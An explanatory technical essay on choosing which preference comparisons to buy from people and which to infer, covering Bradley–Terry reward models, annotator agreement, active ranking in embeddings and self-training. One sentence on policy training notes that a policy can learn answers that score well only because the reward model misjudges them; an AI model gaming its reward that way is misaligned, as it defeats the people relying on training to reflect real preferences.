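# Choosing which preference comparisons to ask people and which to infer

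## Pairwise preference labels and what they cost

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that infers what people want from their choices. In its most common form, a person sees two items side by side, such as two chatbot answers to the same question, and says which is better. The pair with its question is a comparison, and the person's answer is a human label. Companies that build large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, collect human labels in bulk and use them to train the models to give answers that people like. This process is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In an early and widely used example, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic gathered about 160,000 comparisons for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

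Each of those labels took somebody's time. But a model trained on the first few thousand can often predict later ones, so buying them all may be wasteful. Whether a comparison should go to a person or a model depends on how much the label would add to training and what it would cost.

### Comparing instead of scoring

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give a typical comparison in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources, since political positions change. The user preferred the second answer. The label records only that preference, not the reason for it or how much better the answer was. The label also doesn't show whether the preferred answer is correct. Lambert points out in his textbook, also titled *Reinforcement Learning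 from Human Feedback*, that the chosen answer may only be the less wrong of two wrong ones.

One advantage of comparisons is that they don't need a shared scale. Scores from 1 to 5 would seem to hold more information, but one person's 4 may be another's 3. The psychologist Louis Thurstone argued in 1927 that people tell two things apart more reliably than they assign a value to one thing alone. Lambert also prefers comparisons to asking people to write model answers, because people can judge work that they could not have produced themselves.

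*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested pairwise comparison against checklist scoring with 51 practising lawyers. For each of 30 legal tasks, a language model wrote versions at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers compared the versions in pairs on some tasks and scored them against a detailed checklist on others. They picked the version of higher intended quality in 66.9% of comparisons, while the checklist scores put it ahead only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The median time was 1.92 minutes for a comparison and 4.73 minutes for a checklist.

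The advantage is partly due to length. The better versions were usually longer, and when the researchers reversed which version was longer in 300 matched comparisons, they estimated that about two thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference followed length. Choosing the longer version may also explain some of the speed. A checklist also shows where a piece of work falls short, which a preference alone cannot. Still, according to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of his course, almost everyone trains on pairs reduced to a chosen and a rejected item, even where the labeller gave a finer judgment.

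### From labels to a reward model or a policy

To learn from comparisons, a system needs a link between hidden quality and visible choices. The standard link is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a score r and assumes that the chance of a person preferring item A to item B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

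If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. A difference of 3 gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, so the data determine only the differences between scores.

A reward model produces these scores. Developers usually take a trained language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train the model until the formula gives high probability to the answers people gave. Bai and colleagues tested how accurate these probabilities were. For reward models trained only on helpfulness labels, the share of correct predictions at each score gap closely followed the Bradley–Terry curve. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident.

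The formula still rests on a strong assumption. A single score per item implies a consistent ranking, but people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert adds in the lecture that preferences change over time and with framing, and that a single number has to represent tone, honesty, length and much else.

Developers then use the scores to train a policy, the model whose behaviour they want to change. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, since a policy that moves too far can learn to write answers that score well only because the reward model misjudges them.

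Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, describe it as rewriting the reward model as an implicit function of the policy. Roughly, an answer's score measures how much more likely the policy is to give that answer than the starting model was, so fitting the scores to the labels changes the policy itself. Both DPO and training with a separate reward model treat a label filled in by a model the same as one given by a person, so the filled-in label has just as much influence even when it is wrong.

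### Why many labels are redundant

A reward model first converts each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that holds the information the model has extracted from the item. The embedding can be treated as a point in space, and its position carries information about preference. In LLaMA 7B, a language model of modest size, the list has 4,096 numbers. The simplest kind of reward model scores an item with a weighted sum of these numbers, using the same weights for every item.

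Answers overlap because they depend on those shared weights. For example, 100 flats that differ only in rent and commuting time make 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. If a tenant trades money for time at a fixed rate, that rate determines their preference in every pair, and a handful of answers would be enough to estimate it and predict nearly all the others. Even without an embedding, consistent preferences make most of the questions unnecessary. If somebody prefers A to B and B to C, we can infer that they prefer A to C, and merge sort, a standard sorting method, puts 100 items in order with at most 573 comparisons.

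Real people answer less consistently than the tenants in the example. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) simulated 100 items with noisy answers and ties, and gave most of the methods they compared around 550 pairs, a ninth of all possible pairs. Galatolo and Beloucif used real data, training a very small model on 500 labelled pairs and having it label up to 50,000 more. With one language model, the small model's labels matched the originals about 58% of the time on one dataset and 75% on another. Some labels can therefore be inferred from others, but how well this works depends heavily on the data.

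A developer has three options for any given pair. They can pay a person to label it. They can infer the label, either by deducing it from the items' known positions in an embedding or by using a model's prediction, and accept some risk of error. Or they can leave the pair out and lose only the information it would have provided. People tend to forget this last option, though it is often the sensible one for pairs where nobody can tell which item is better. Bai and colleagues dropped pairs, but only after paying for the labels. Their labellers marked how strong each preference was, and the researchers kept only comparisons with a preference above the weakest grade. Choosing among the options in advance means weighing the price of a label against the harm that a wrong or missing one would do.

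### Not knowing enough, and nothing more to know

A reward model may give 50% for a pair because it hasn't learned enough or because people disagree about which is better. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric. For example, a model might score two memos on an obscure point of tax law equally only because its training data contained nothing similar, even though tax lawyers would all immediately choose the same one. But if readers are evenly split between two short poems about a goldfish, 50% is the right answer.

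The distinction matters for the budget because the model predicts 50% in both cases. A human label on the tax memos helps the model predict preferences between other tax memos. A label on the poems is close to random, and the next reader may well choose the other poem. A developer who sends every 50% pair to people will spend part of the money on these near-random labels.

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos list subjective criteria, different weights on the same criteria, and difficulty in seeing a difference as sources of disagreement. Carelessness is another. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models an annotator (a person who labels for pay) as someone who treats some comparisons with care and answers the rest at random. Suppose 90% of careful people prefer A, and the annotator is careful four times out of five. The annotator then picks A with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2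 × 0.5, or 82%. Better pay or supervision could recover the lost eight points, but it would not remove the disagreement from the 10% of careful people who prefer B.

Changing the question can reduce disagreement too. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed on 61.65% of pairs when a single question covered both helpfulness and safety. When the researchers asked about each separately, agreement rose to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. Some of the disagreement on the single question probably arose because some workers were judging helpfulness and others safety.

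### What annotator agreement implies

Even if two people agree on only 63% of pairs, a model can predict a person's answer more than 63% of the time. We can work out how much more with a little algebra.

If a share m of annotators prefers the more popular item in a pair, two annotators picked at random agree with probability m² + (1 − m)². The best possible predictor always names the more popular item, so it matches a single annotator with probability m. Writing m as ½ + d, with d between 0 and ½, makes agreement ½ + 2d² and the predictor's accuracy ½ + d. An overall agreement of 63% therefore fixes the average of d² across pairs at 0.065, but it doesn't fix the average of d, which determines the predictor's overall accuracy.

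At one extreme, everybody agrees on 26% of the pairs and the other 74% are coin flips. The predictor is right on all of the first group and half of the second, so it scores 63%. At the other extreme, all pairs are equally noisy. Then d is the square root of 0.065, about 0.255, and the predictor scores 75.5%. Every other mixture gives a score between these two. The agreement rate A is therefore a lower bound on the best predictor's score, and the upper bound is ½(1 + √(2A − 1)).

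The 63% figure comes from Bai and colleagues' dataset, HH-RLHF, and measures agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers on about 320 pairs. Later papers often quote it simply as agreement between annotators, including Galatolo and Beloucif, who treat it as a ceiling that their 57–62% nearly reaches. Two crowd workers might agree more or less often, so the range of 63% to 75.5% holds only if the figure also applies within one group. A sample of 320 has a margin of error of about five points either way, and Bai and colleagues suspected that theirs was unrepresentative because their reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

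The same measurement is direct evidence against the ceiling. The reward model agreed with the crowd workers more often than the researchers did, and its largest version agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowd workers did.

A benchmark from OpenAI shows how the misreading flatters a model. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had professionals compare pieces of work from their own occupations. The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time, which the paper describes as only 5% below the human figure. By the formula, though, the best possible grader would score somewhere between 71% and 82%. The shortfall could be as small as five points or as large as sixteen. (The experts could also declare ties, so the formula fits only roughly.)

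The calculation treats annotators as interchangeable. Part of their disagreement comes from stable differences between people, so a predictor that is given the annotator's identity can exceed the upper figure. The calculation also requires the rate of agreement between pairs of individuals. Yang and colleagues report that a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers in 66.2% of cases, but the calculation does not apply to that figure because a majority vote already approximates the best predictor.

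### Prices and times

Published prices for a single crowd comparison are scarce, and we found no reliable one from 2025 or 2026. Lambert says a smaller contract for preference data is worth about $500,000 and is delivered over about six weeks, with much of the early work thrown away, but does not say how many comparisons the money buys.

Only the lawyers and the GDPval professionals in the table made pairwise comparisons, but the other labelling tasks at least indicate the scale of the costs. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) covers hate speech in TikTok comments, and *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) covers opinions expressed in short texts. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), people marked passages within a text, and in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), they judged whether "they" referred to one person or several.

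| Who labels | Source | Time per item | Price per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | not given | $0.083 |
| Crowd workers | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* | not given | £0.41 for three labels |
| Crowd workers | *LLMs as Span Annotators* | 129 seconds | about $0.50 |
| Crowd workers | *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* | about 36–72 seconds | $0.41, or $0.93 if usable |
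| Lawyers | Yang and colleagues | 1.92 minutes (median) | about $4 or $32 |
| Professionals in many fields | Patwardhan and colleagues | over an hour | not given |
| GPT-5.2 | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | not given | $0.001 |
| o3-mini | *LLMs as Span Annotators* | not given | $0.0036 |
| Self-hosted model to GPT-5.2 Pro | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* | not given | $0.0025 to $0.36 (estimates) |

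In the pronoun study, quality control more than doubled the price of a usable label, because the researchers had to pay every crowd worker but kept only the answers of those who passed their checks.

Most of the cost of expert comparisons is the time experts spend reading. The lawyers' figures value their time at $125 an hour for those recruited through a data company and $1,000 an hour for those at large firms. Nobody actually paid these sums, because many of the lawyers worked for free. At the lower rate, an hour-long comparison like those in GDPval would cost $125. *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists.

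An AI judge, a language model that answers comparisons in a person's place, costs roughly 80 to 140 times less than a person in the two studies that allow a direct calculation, but the saving depends on the model. GPT-5.2 Pro costs $21 per million tokens (word fragments) read and $168 per million written, so a judge that reads 3,000 tokens of question and answers and writes 500 of reasoning would cost about 15 cents per comparison. That is more than a crowd worker's hate-speech label costs. A chapter summary from the publisher Manning gives the rule of thumb that human preference data has a lot of noise and little bias, while AI-generated data has the reverse. Asking a second and third person will average out some of the noise, but asking the same AI judge again mostly repeats its bias.

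## Deducing answers from items' positions in a known embedding

A computer can easily work out labels that follow from earlier answers. Requiring the answers to be consistent gives a few such labels. An embedding gives many more, because we can use an answer about two items to learn something about every other item whose position we know. In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) used this in a procedure that asks a person a question only when the earlier answers don't determine the result. They also calculated how many questions the procedure needs.

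### Preferences as distances

The procedure starts from an embedding in which every item has a known position. The person also has a position in this space, initially unknown, which psychologists call the ideal point because an item there would suit the person perfectly. The person prefers whichever of two items is closer to this point. For example, if coffees lie along a line from bitter to sweet, somebody whose ideal is one sugar prefers a cup with two sugars to a cup with four.

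A weighted sum of features can't express this kind of taste, because more of a good feature always raises the score. The ideal-point model also covers weighted sums, as Jamieson and Nowak point out. An ideal point extremely far away in one direction has the same effect as "the more, the better".

In a plane, the line midway between two items, at right angles to the segment joining them, separates the people nearer to one item from those nearer to the other. A person's answer to a comparison of the two items therefore shows which side of the line they are on. In three dimensions the boundary is a plane, and in general it is called a hyperplane. A few answers confine the person to a region with flat sides. The boundaries for all pairs cut the space into cells, and each cell corresponds to one complete ranking of the items.

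A comparison is ambiguous if its boundary passes through the region where the person could still be. Otherwise, the whole region lies on one side of the boundary and only one answer is possible. Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm puts the items in random order, adds them one at a time, and compares each new item with every earlier one. The person answers the ambiguous comparisons, and the computer fills in the rest, which the paper calls imputing the label.

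### Five items on a line

Suppose five items lie at 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11 on a line, and the algorithm takes them in the order 2, 7, 4, 1, 11. On a line, the boundary between two items is their midpoint.

The person first prefers 2 to 7, so their ideal point is below 4.5. They then prefer 4 to 2, which puts it above 3. The midpoint of 4 and 7 is 5.5, which is outside the remaining range, so the person must prefer 4 and there is no need to ask. Next, they prefer 7 to 1, which raises the lower limit to 4. No midpoint falls between 4 and 4.5, so these three answers settle all ten pairs, including those with item 11, which wasn't in any of the questions.

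| Pair | Midpoint | Source of the label | Preferred item | Preferred item if the ideal point is 6.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 7 | 4.5 | person | 2 | **7** |
| 2 and 4 | 3 | person | 4 | 4 |
| 7 and 4 | 5.5 | deduction | 4 | **7** |
| 2 and 1 | 1.5 | deduction | 2 | 2 |
| 7 and 1 | 4 | person | 7 | 7 |
| 4 and 1 | 2.5 | deduction | 4 | 4 |
| 2 and 11 | 6.5 | deduction | 2 | 2 |
| 7 and 11 | 9 | deduction | 7 | 7 |
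| 4 and 11 | 7.5 | deduction | 4 | 4 |
| 1 and 11 | 6 | deduction | 1 | **11** |

The last column shows the result if the ideal point is really 6.2 and the first answer was a slip. The other two answers are correct, but three of the ten labels are wrong, including two for pairs the person never saw. The wrong labels belong to the pairs whose midpoints lie between the true position and the deduced one. If the ideal point had been 10, the same slip would have produced six wrong labels, although a person that far from the boundary is also less likely to slip.

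The algorithm can't detect this mistake because it only asks about pairs where either answer would fit the earlier ones, so the answers it collects can never contradict each other. The questions it skips as redundant are the ones that could expose such errors. For example, if asked to compare 4 and 7, the person would have chosen 7, which is impossible for an ideal point below 4.5.

### How many questions 100 items need

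One hundred items make 4,950 pairs. No question is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the rankings still possible, so the number of possible rankings sets a lower bound on the number of questions needed.

| What we know about the items | Possible rankings | Minimum number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 525 |
| Positions on a line | 4,951 | 13 |
| Positions in a plane | 12,092,026 | 24 |
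| Positions in three dimensions | about 19 billion | 35 |

The counts for embeddings come from adding one item at a time. Write Q(n, d) for the number of cells that n items create in d dimensions. The newest item brings n − 1 new boundaries, and each of them splits Q(n − 1, d − 1) cells in two, so

Q(n, d) = Q(n − 1, d) + (n − 1) × Q(n − 1, d − 1)

When n items lie in d dimensions and n is much larger than d, there are roughly n²ᵈ / (2ᵈ d!) possible rankings, so the minimum number of questions grows like 2d log₂ n. For 100 items on a line, the minimum is 13, and a binary search through the midpoints between items achieves it. In higher dimensions, the minimum usually can't be achieved, because no available pair splits the remaining rankings evenly. Jamieson and Nowak simulated 100 random items in 1 to 100 dimensions with error-free answers, and their algorithm never needed more than twice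 the minimum.

Deduction saves fewer comparisons as the number of dimensions rises. With 99 or more dimensions, 100 items can be ranked in any order, so their positions rule out no answers. LLaMA 7B's embedding has 4,096 dimensions, so pure deduction can help there only if preferences depend on a few directions in the embedding and we know which ones.

### Why later items need so few questions

Most of the saving comes from items added late. When k items are already placed in a plane, the boundaries between pairs of them number about k²/2 and cut the plane into about k⁴/8 cells. The answers so far have placed the person in one of these cells. Pairing a new item with an earlier one adds a line, which the old boundaries cut into about k²/2 pieces, each inside a different cell. If every cell is equally likely to hold the person, the chance that the new line passes through the right one is k²/2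 divided by k⁴/8, or 4/k². In d dimensions the same reasoning gives roughly 2d/k², up to a constant factor.

With 50 items in a plane, the line for a new pair passes through 1,226 of 731,326 cells, or about 1 in 600. The fifty-first item forms 50 new pairs, so placing it takes 0.08 questions on average, and most such items need none. In general, adding an item to k others in d dimensions takes about 2d/k questions. The sum of 1/k up to n grows like the logarithm of n, so ranking all n items takes on the order of d log n questions.

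This average assumes that all rankings are equally likely, which is unrealistic because some tastes are much more common than others. Jamieson and Nowak show that if no ranking is more than c times as likely as it would be under equal odds, the average number of questions rises by at most a factor of c.

Some arrangements of items can require many more questions than the average. In the paper's example, items along a parabola create one cell with n − 1 sides. To establish that somebody is in that cell, the algorithm has to ask about every side, because skipping one would leave the neighbouring cell possible. For 100 items, that means at least 99 questions, about four times the minimum for a plane.

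### Random questions and approximate rankings

Random questions are bad at finding an exact ranking because each side of the person's cell comes from one particular pair, and no other answer can replace it. In the five-item example, the limits of 4 and 4.5 came from comparing 7 with 1 and 7 with 2. Three pairs drawn at random from the ten include both of those pairs only one time in 15.

When 100 items lie in a plane, randomly chosen comparisons can determine the exact ranking only if they include at least two particular pairs, and usually more. Asking about a random half of the 4,950 pairs therefore determines the ranking at most 25% of the time. A 50% chance requires at least 3,500 questions.

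But few applications need every pair to be right. After a moderate number of questions, the person's region is small, and only a small share of the boundaries still cross it. Jamieson and Nowak prove that if we correctly rank m randomly chosen items, any full ranking consistent with that order gets only a share of order d/m² of all pairs wrong. In a plane, ignoring the constant, ranking 20 items would reduce the error to about 0.5%. Merge sort can rank 20 items with at most 69 comparisons, without using the embedding.

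Massimino and Davenport (2018), in *As you like it*, reach a similar conclusion for random pairs. They need roughly d/ε comparisons, up to a constant factor, to locate an ideal point to within a distance ε. A close estimate is accurate enough to infer most labels, because nearby ideal points imply the same answer for most pairs. In their model, with items scattered at random, two points separated by a twentieth of the region's radius imply different answers to at most 4% of comparisons on average.

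Choosing questions carefully matters more when we want greater precision. With random questions, locating somebody ten times as precisely takes about ten times as many answers. *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* (Canal, Massimino and colleagues, 2019) shows that even the best possible questions need about one answer per dimension of the embedding to halve the typical error. At that rate, a tenfold improvement in a two-dimensional embedding would take about seven extra answers.

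### Asking again when answers may be wrong

Jamieson and Nowak first consider errors that are independent each time a question is asked, as when every answer comes from a different member of a group. They repeat each ambiguous question and take the majority vote, which requires many labels. Suppose that 20% of answers are wrong and that we need only 24 questions, the minimum for 100 items in a plane. To be 95% sure that every majority is right, we would need 19 votes on each question, or 456 human labels.

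Errors also increase the number of labels needed to sort without an embedding. An answer with a 20% error rate carries at most about 0.28 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a reliable answer. This raises the minimum from 24 to roughly 85 labels with the embedding, and from 525 to roughly 1,890 without it. The embedding still helps greatly, but settling every question by a separate vote wastes much of the information in people's answers. The same happens in ordinary sorting, where repeating each comparison about log n times raises the total from order n log n to n log² n, according to *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023), while an algorithm from 1994 stays at n log n.

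Repeating a question doesn't help when errors are persistent, meaning that the same question always gets the same wrong answer. Persistent errors are a natural assumption when we want to know one person's taste, because that person may repeat what they said before. If they get a pair wrong, we can't distinguish their true ranking from one that differs only in that pair.

Without an embedding, the best we can hope for is a nearly correct order. *Noisy sorting without resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) showed that the order that best fits the answers is close to the true one, even though nobody can recover the true order of a long list exactly. *Optimal Sorting with Persistent Comparison Errors* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2018) gives a fast algorithm that very probably puts every item in a list of n within order log n places of its correct position, which is the best any algorithm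 can guarantee. This guarantee covers error rates below 1 in 16, but people judging chatbot answers disagree far more often than that.

### Voting through third items

Jamieson and Nowak handle persistent errors by asking about other pairs. To decide between A and B, they look for items that might rank between them. If C is such an item, the answers A over C and C over B together count as a vote for A, while B over C and C over A count as a vote for B. They ignore mixed answers.

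Suppose again that 20% of answers are wrong and that A is truly better than B. An item that ranks between them produces a vote for A 64% of the time and a vote for B 4% of the time. An item that ranks outside them produces a vote for A 16% of the time and a vote for B equally often, so these votes cancel out on average.

The algorithm can't identify which items rank between A and B, so it draws from all the items whose comparison with A, B or both is ambiguous. Jamieson and Nowak argue that at least a third of these should rank between A and B. Each vote takes two questions. If A and B are so close that there are too few candidates, the algorithm leaves out the newer item and continues.

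The theory behind this version is weak at realistic sizes. With 100 items and 15 votes per decision, the theorem would guarantee a correct ranking of only four items. It doesn't guarantee even that, because with 15 votes its bound on the probability of failure exceeds 1, however accurate the answers are. We therefore have to judge the method by its performance on data.

### The audio test

Jamieson and Nowak used 100 sounds and people's judgments of how similar each pair was. They took each sound in turn as a reference, in place of a person. To determine which of two other sounds was more like the reference, they used the recorded similarity scores instead of asking people live questions. The errors were persistent because repeating a comparison would use the same scores.

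To get positions, the researchers fitted an embedding to the similarity scores, in two and then three dimensions. They ran the algorithm with 15 votes per decision and compared its output with the human labels for all pairs.

| | Two dimensions | Three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons asked | 14.5% | 18.5% |
| Disagreement with human labels, fitted embedding | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Disagreement with human labels, algorithm | 0.31 | 0.29 |

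The figures for the fitted embedding use the reference sound's own position, so they involve no questions and no search. In two dimensions, 23% of labels are wrong simply because distances in the plane don't reproduce people's judgments. Some of that may be noise in the judgments themselves. The algorithm adds another 0.08 because it has to locate the reference from a limited number of answers, some of them wrong. (The paper's text puts the difference at 0.07, but its table gives 0.08 in both cases.)

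So roughly three quarters of the disagreement would remain even if we knew the ideal point. Asking more questions to locate the point can't remove that part, but a better embedding might. Adding the third dimension reduced both error figures by 0.02 but raised the share of questions asked by four percentage points.

The saving is also less impressive than the percentages make it seem. In two dimensions, 14.5% of comparisons is about 700 questions for each reference sound, and in three dimensions, 18.5% is about 900. Merge sort would have needed at most 573, without an embedding. Its result might have been worse, since it has no protection against errors, but the researchers didn't test it or any other baseline on these data. The percentages also leave out the similarity judgments used to build the embedding. The researchers tested the embedding on the same judgments they fitted it to, so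 its errors would probably be higher for a new listener.

### Treating answers as evidence

Canal and colleagues replace strict deduction with probabilities. Instead of cutting away everything on the wrong side of a boundary, each answer makes positions on one side more likely and positions on the other side less likely. If w is the ideal point and p and q are two items, the chance of preferring p is

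P(p preferred to q) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(‖w − q‖² − ‖w − p‖²)))

where ‖w − p‖ is the distance between w and p. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a score that falls with squared distance. The constant k sets how reliable the answers are. At k = 0 people choose at random, and as k grows the formula approaches the error-free case.

In the five-item example, this keeps one mistaken answer from ruling out the person's true position. With k = 0.1, somebody at 6.2 would choose 2 over 7 about 15% of the time. After the same three answers, and with no prior reason to favour either position, 6.2 is still a little more than half as likely as 4.25, which is in the middle of the range that strict deduction gave. Further questions can still correct the mistake.

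To choose those questions, Canal and colleagues' reference method picks the pair whose answer should reduce uncertainty about the ideal point the most. It measures how unpredictable the answer is, then subtracts how unpredictable it would still be if we knew the ideal point exactly. The method therefore doesn't favor a pair of goldfish poems just because readers split evenly between them.

The calculation is slow when there are many pairs, so the researchers developed two approximations. Both favour boundaries that cut across the direction in which the ideal point is most uncertain. One also favours pairs with a predicted probability near 50%, while the other, which needs less computation, favours boundaries near the current best estimate. These rules would have to be adapted to choose questions for a reward model, which has no ideal point to locate.

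Canal and colleagues tested the methods on 10,000 foods, with simulated people who each answered up to 80 questions. In a four-dimensional embedding, all three methods located the ideal point much more accurately than random questions did and produced better rankings. Surprisingly, random questions combined with the probabilistic estimate beat Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm with repeated votes.

How a system uses the answers can therefore matter as much as which questions it asks. Repetition partly explains this, since with five votes per question, 80 labels would cover only 16 different questions. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the older algorithm, which produces a ranking and had to be extended to estimate a point. The probabilistic methods also knew the formula that generated the answers, all of which were simulated. When the researchers generated the errors with a different formula,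 every method did worse but the order stayed the same.

The foods' positions came from 958,479 earlier human judgments of similarity, which Canal and colleagues explicitly exclude from their count of the questions needed. It would take about 12,000 people answering 80 questions each to give that many judgments. An embedding like this makes sense for a service that will use it with many customers, but not for a single ranking.

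### When distance is a poor guide

With a constant k, the formula also predicts near-certain answers about items that are very far apart, even when the person is almost equally far from both. Someone at 6.2 who compares items at −94 and 107 is about 100 units from each, but with k = 0.1 the formula gives a probability of more than 99.99% that they prefer the slightly nearer one. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) lets the noise grow with the squared distance from the person to each item. With its noise setting at 0.1, the probability in this example drops to 52%.

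Under this model, the most useful pairs are neither too similar nor too different, and they lie on opposite sides of the current estimate. The method calculates the ideal pair and then looks for real items close to it. In a test using one person's recorded preferences on summaries of Reddit posts, it was about as accurate as a search through all available pairs and took much less computing time. It doesn't reduce the number of human labels.

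Plain distance can also give the wrong weight to features. Two flats may be far apart in an embedding because of their floor plans, even if a tenant doesn't care about floor plans. *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons* (2020) presents a method that uses a person's answers to learn both their ideal point and how much each feature, or combination of features, should count towards distance. Embeddings from language models need a similar correction. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) describes how these embeddings mix the opinion in a text with its wording, so two statements with opposite opinions can be closer together than two that agree.

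## Predicting answers with a reward model or a language model's activations

Deduction works when the items' positions are already known and a few directions decide people's preferences. With chatbot answers, a reward model has to learn which directions in its embedding matter from a limited number of human labels, so it can only predict the label of a new pair with some confidence. When two answers' scores differ by 1, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. If that probability is right, a developer who fills in the label accepts a 27% chance of error.

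### Calibration and thresholds

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 73% of the predictions it makes with 73% confidence are correct. If the model is calibrated, the expected error rate of a batch of inferred labels is 1 minus their average confidence. Developers often keep only the predictions above a confidence threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the error rate but also lowers coverage, the share of pairs that get a label.

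Suppose a model predicts 10,000 labels: 3,000 with an average confidence of 55%, 2,500 with 65%, 2,000 with 75%, 1,500 with 85% and 1,000 with 95%. The last column of the table assumes the model is overconfident and its real accuracy at each level is halfway between 50% and the stated confidence.

| Threshold | Labels kept | Error rate if calibrated | Error rate if overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
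| none | 10,000 | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| 60% | 7,000 | 23.6% | 36.8% |
| 70% | 4,500 | 17.2% | 33.6% |
| 80% | 2,500 | 11.0% | 30.5% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 5.0% | 27.5% |

With the overconfident model, a developer who sets the threshold at 90% gives up nine tenths of the labels. More than a quarter of the remaining labels are wrong, while the developer expects 5% to be.

A high threshold also changes the mix of pairs. It removes pairs people disagree about, like the goldfish poems, and pairs the model hasn't learned to judge, like the tax memos. Losing the poems does little harm, but without the memos the training set is short of the pairs the model has learned least about.

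### Training on the model's own predictions

Self-training turns these predictions into training data. A developer trains a model on the human labels, uses it to predict the missing ones, keeps the predictions above a confidence threshold, and retrains on both the human and inferred labels. The developer can then repeat the cycle with the retrained model.

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) did this with simulated robots. The items were short clips of a robot's movements, and the robot could produce any number of them without extra labelling. The threshold was 99% on most tasks and 99.9% on a few, which correspond to score differences of 4.6 and 6.9 under the Bradley–Terry formula. The researchers also cropped the clips at random and kept the original label, assuming that a slightly shorter clip would get the same judgment. On one difficult manipulation task, the robot reached a success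 rate of nearly 100% with a few hundred answers, compared with about 50% for the same learning method without these additions.

However, a script answered every comparison instead of people, using the task's true reward, so the answers contained no mistakes or disagreements. Human answers can be predicted with near-certainty much less often. If two people agree on 63% of pairs, at most 27% of the pairs can be one-sided enough to justify 99% confidence in a predicted answer.

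Language models need a lower threshold. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, set it at 80%. Their model reads a question with two answers, marked A and B, and picks a letter. Its confidence is the probability it gives to that letter. They trained two open models, Gemma 2B on 175,000 labelled pairs and Llama 3 8B on 43,750, and hid the labels of several hundred thousand more. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench, a test set of 2,985 pairs.

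| Training data | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled pairs only | 52.4% | 68.8% |
| After one round of self-training | 55.3% | 79.0% |
| After two rounds | 62.2% | 82.8% |
| After three rounds | 62.5% | 84.2% |
| All the original labels | 65.8% | 86.2% |

Self-training closed about three quarters of the gap to full labelling for Gemma and nearly nine tenths for Llama. But few projects could afford 175,000 human labels to start with, and He and colleagues warn that a weak first model will produce poor labels. Self-training also failed to fix some weaknesses, such as Gemma's score on one category of difficult chat questions, which stayed at 36%, worse than guessing. The researchers attribute this to length, since the preferred answer tends to be the longer one in ordinary chat pairs and the shorter one in these.

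Gemma was underconfident at first, so the threshold excluded many predictions that were good enough to keep. Only about 135,000 predictions passed in the first round, compared with about 231,000 by the second. After the third round, the model's confidence matched its accuracy more closely.

### Why a model's own label is different from a person's

Suppose a model predicts an 80% chance that a person will prefer item A to item B. Training on a label changes the difference between their scores (A's minus B's) in proportion to the gap between the label and the prediction. If the person prefers A, the difference rises by 0.2 units, and if they prefer B, it falls by 0.8. When the 80% is accurate, these changes cancel out on average, because 0.8 × 0.2 equals 0.2 × 0.8. The model's own label is always A, so training on it raises the difference every time and makes the model more confident without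 any new evidence that its prediction is correct.

If the developer used the 80% itself as the label, the change would be zero. This is the clearest case of a textbook claim that a model trained on all its own predictions ends up where it began, which He and colleagues cite as their reason for using a threshold. A threshold has a drawback, though, because the safest labels also change the model the least. At 99% confidence, the change is only 0.01 units.

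Self-training can still improve predictions, because the model uses the same weights for every pair. When it becomes more confident about one pair, its predictions for others change too. These changes may help or hurt, and when the first prediction was wrong, they can reinforce the error.

### Labelling single answers

Much existing text has only one answer per question, so there is no pair to label. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, label such answers individually. Like DPO, their method trains a policy without a separate reward model. An answer's score is the average log-probability the policy gives its tokens. They use the human-labelled pairs to find the score cutoff that misclassifies the fewest chosen and rejected answers, then treat unlabelled answers above it as chosen and those below it as rejected. Training starts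 on the human labels alone and gradually shifts towards the inferred ones.

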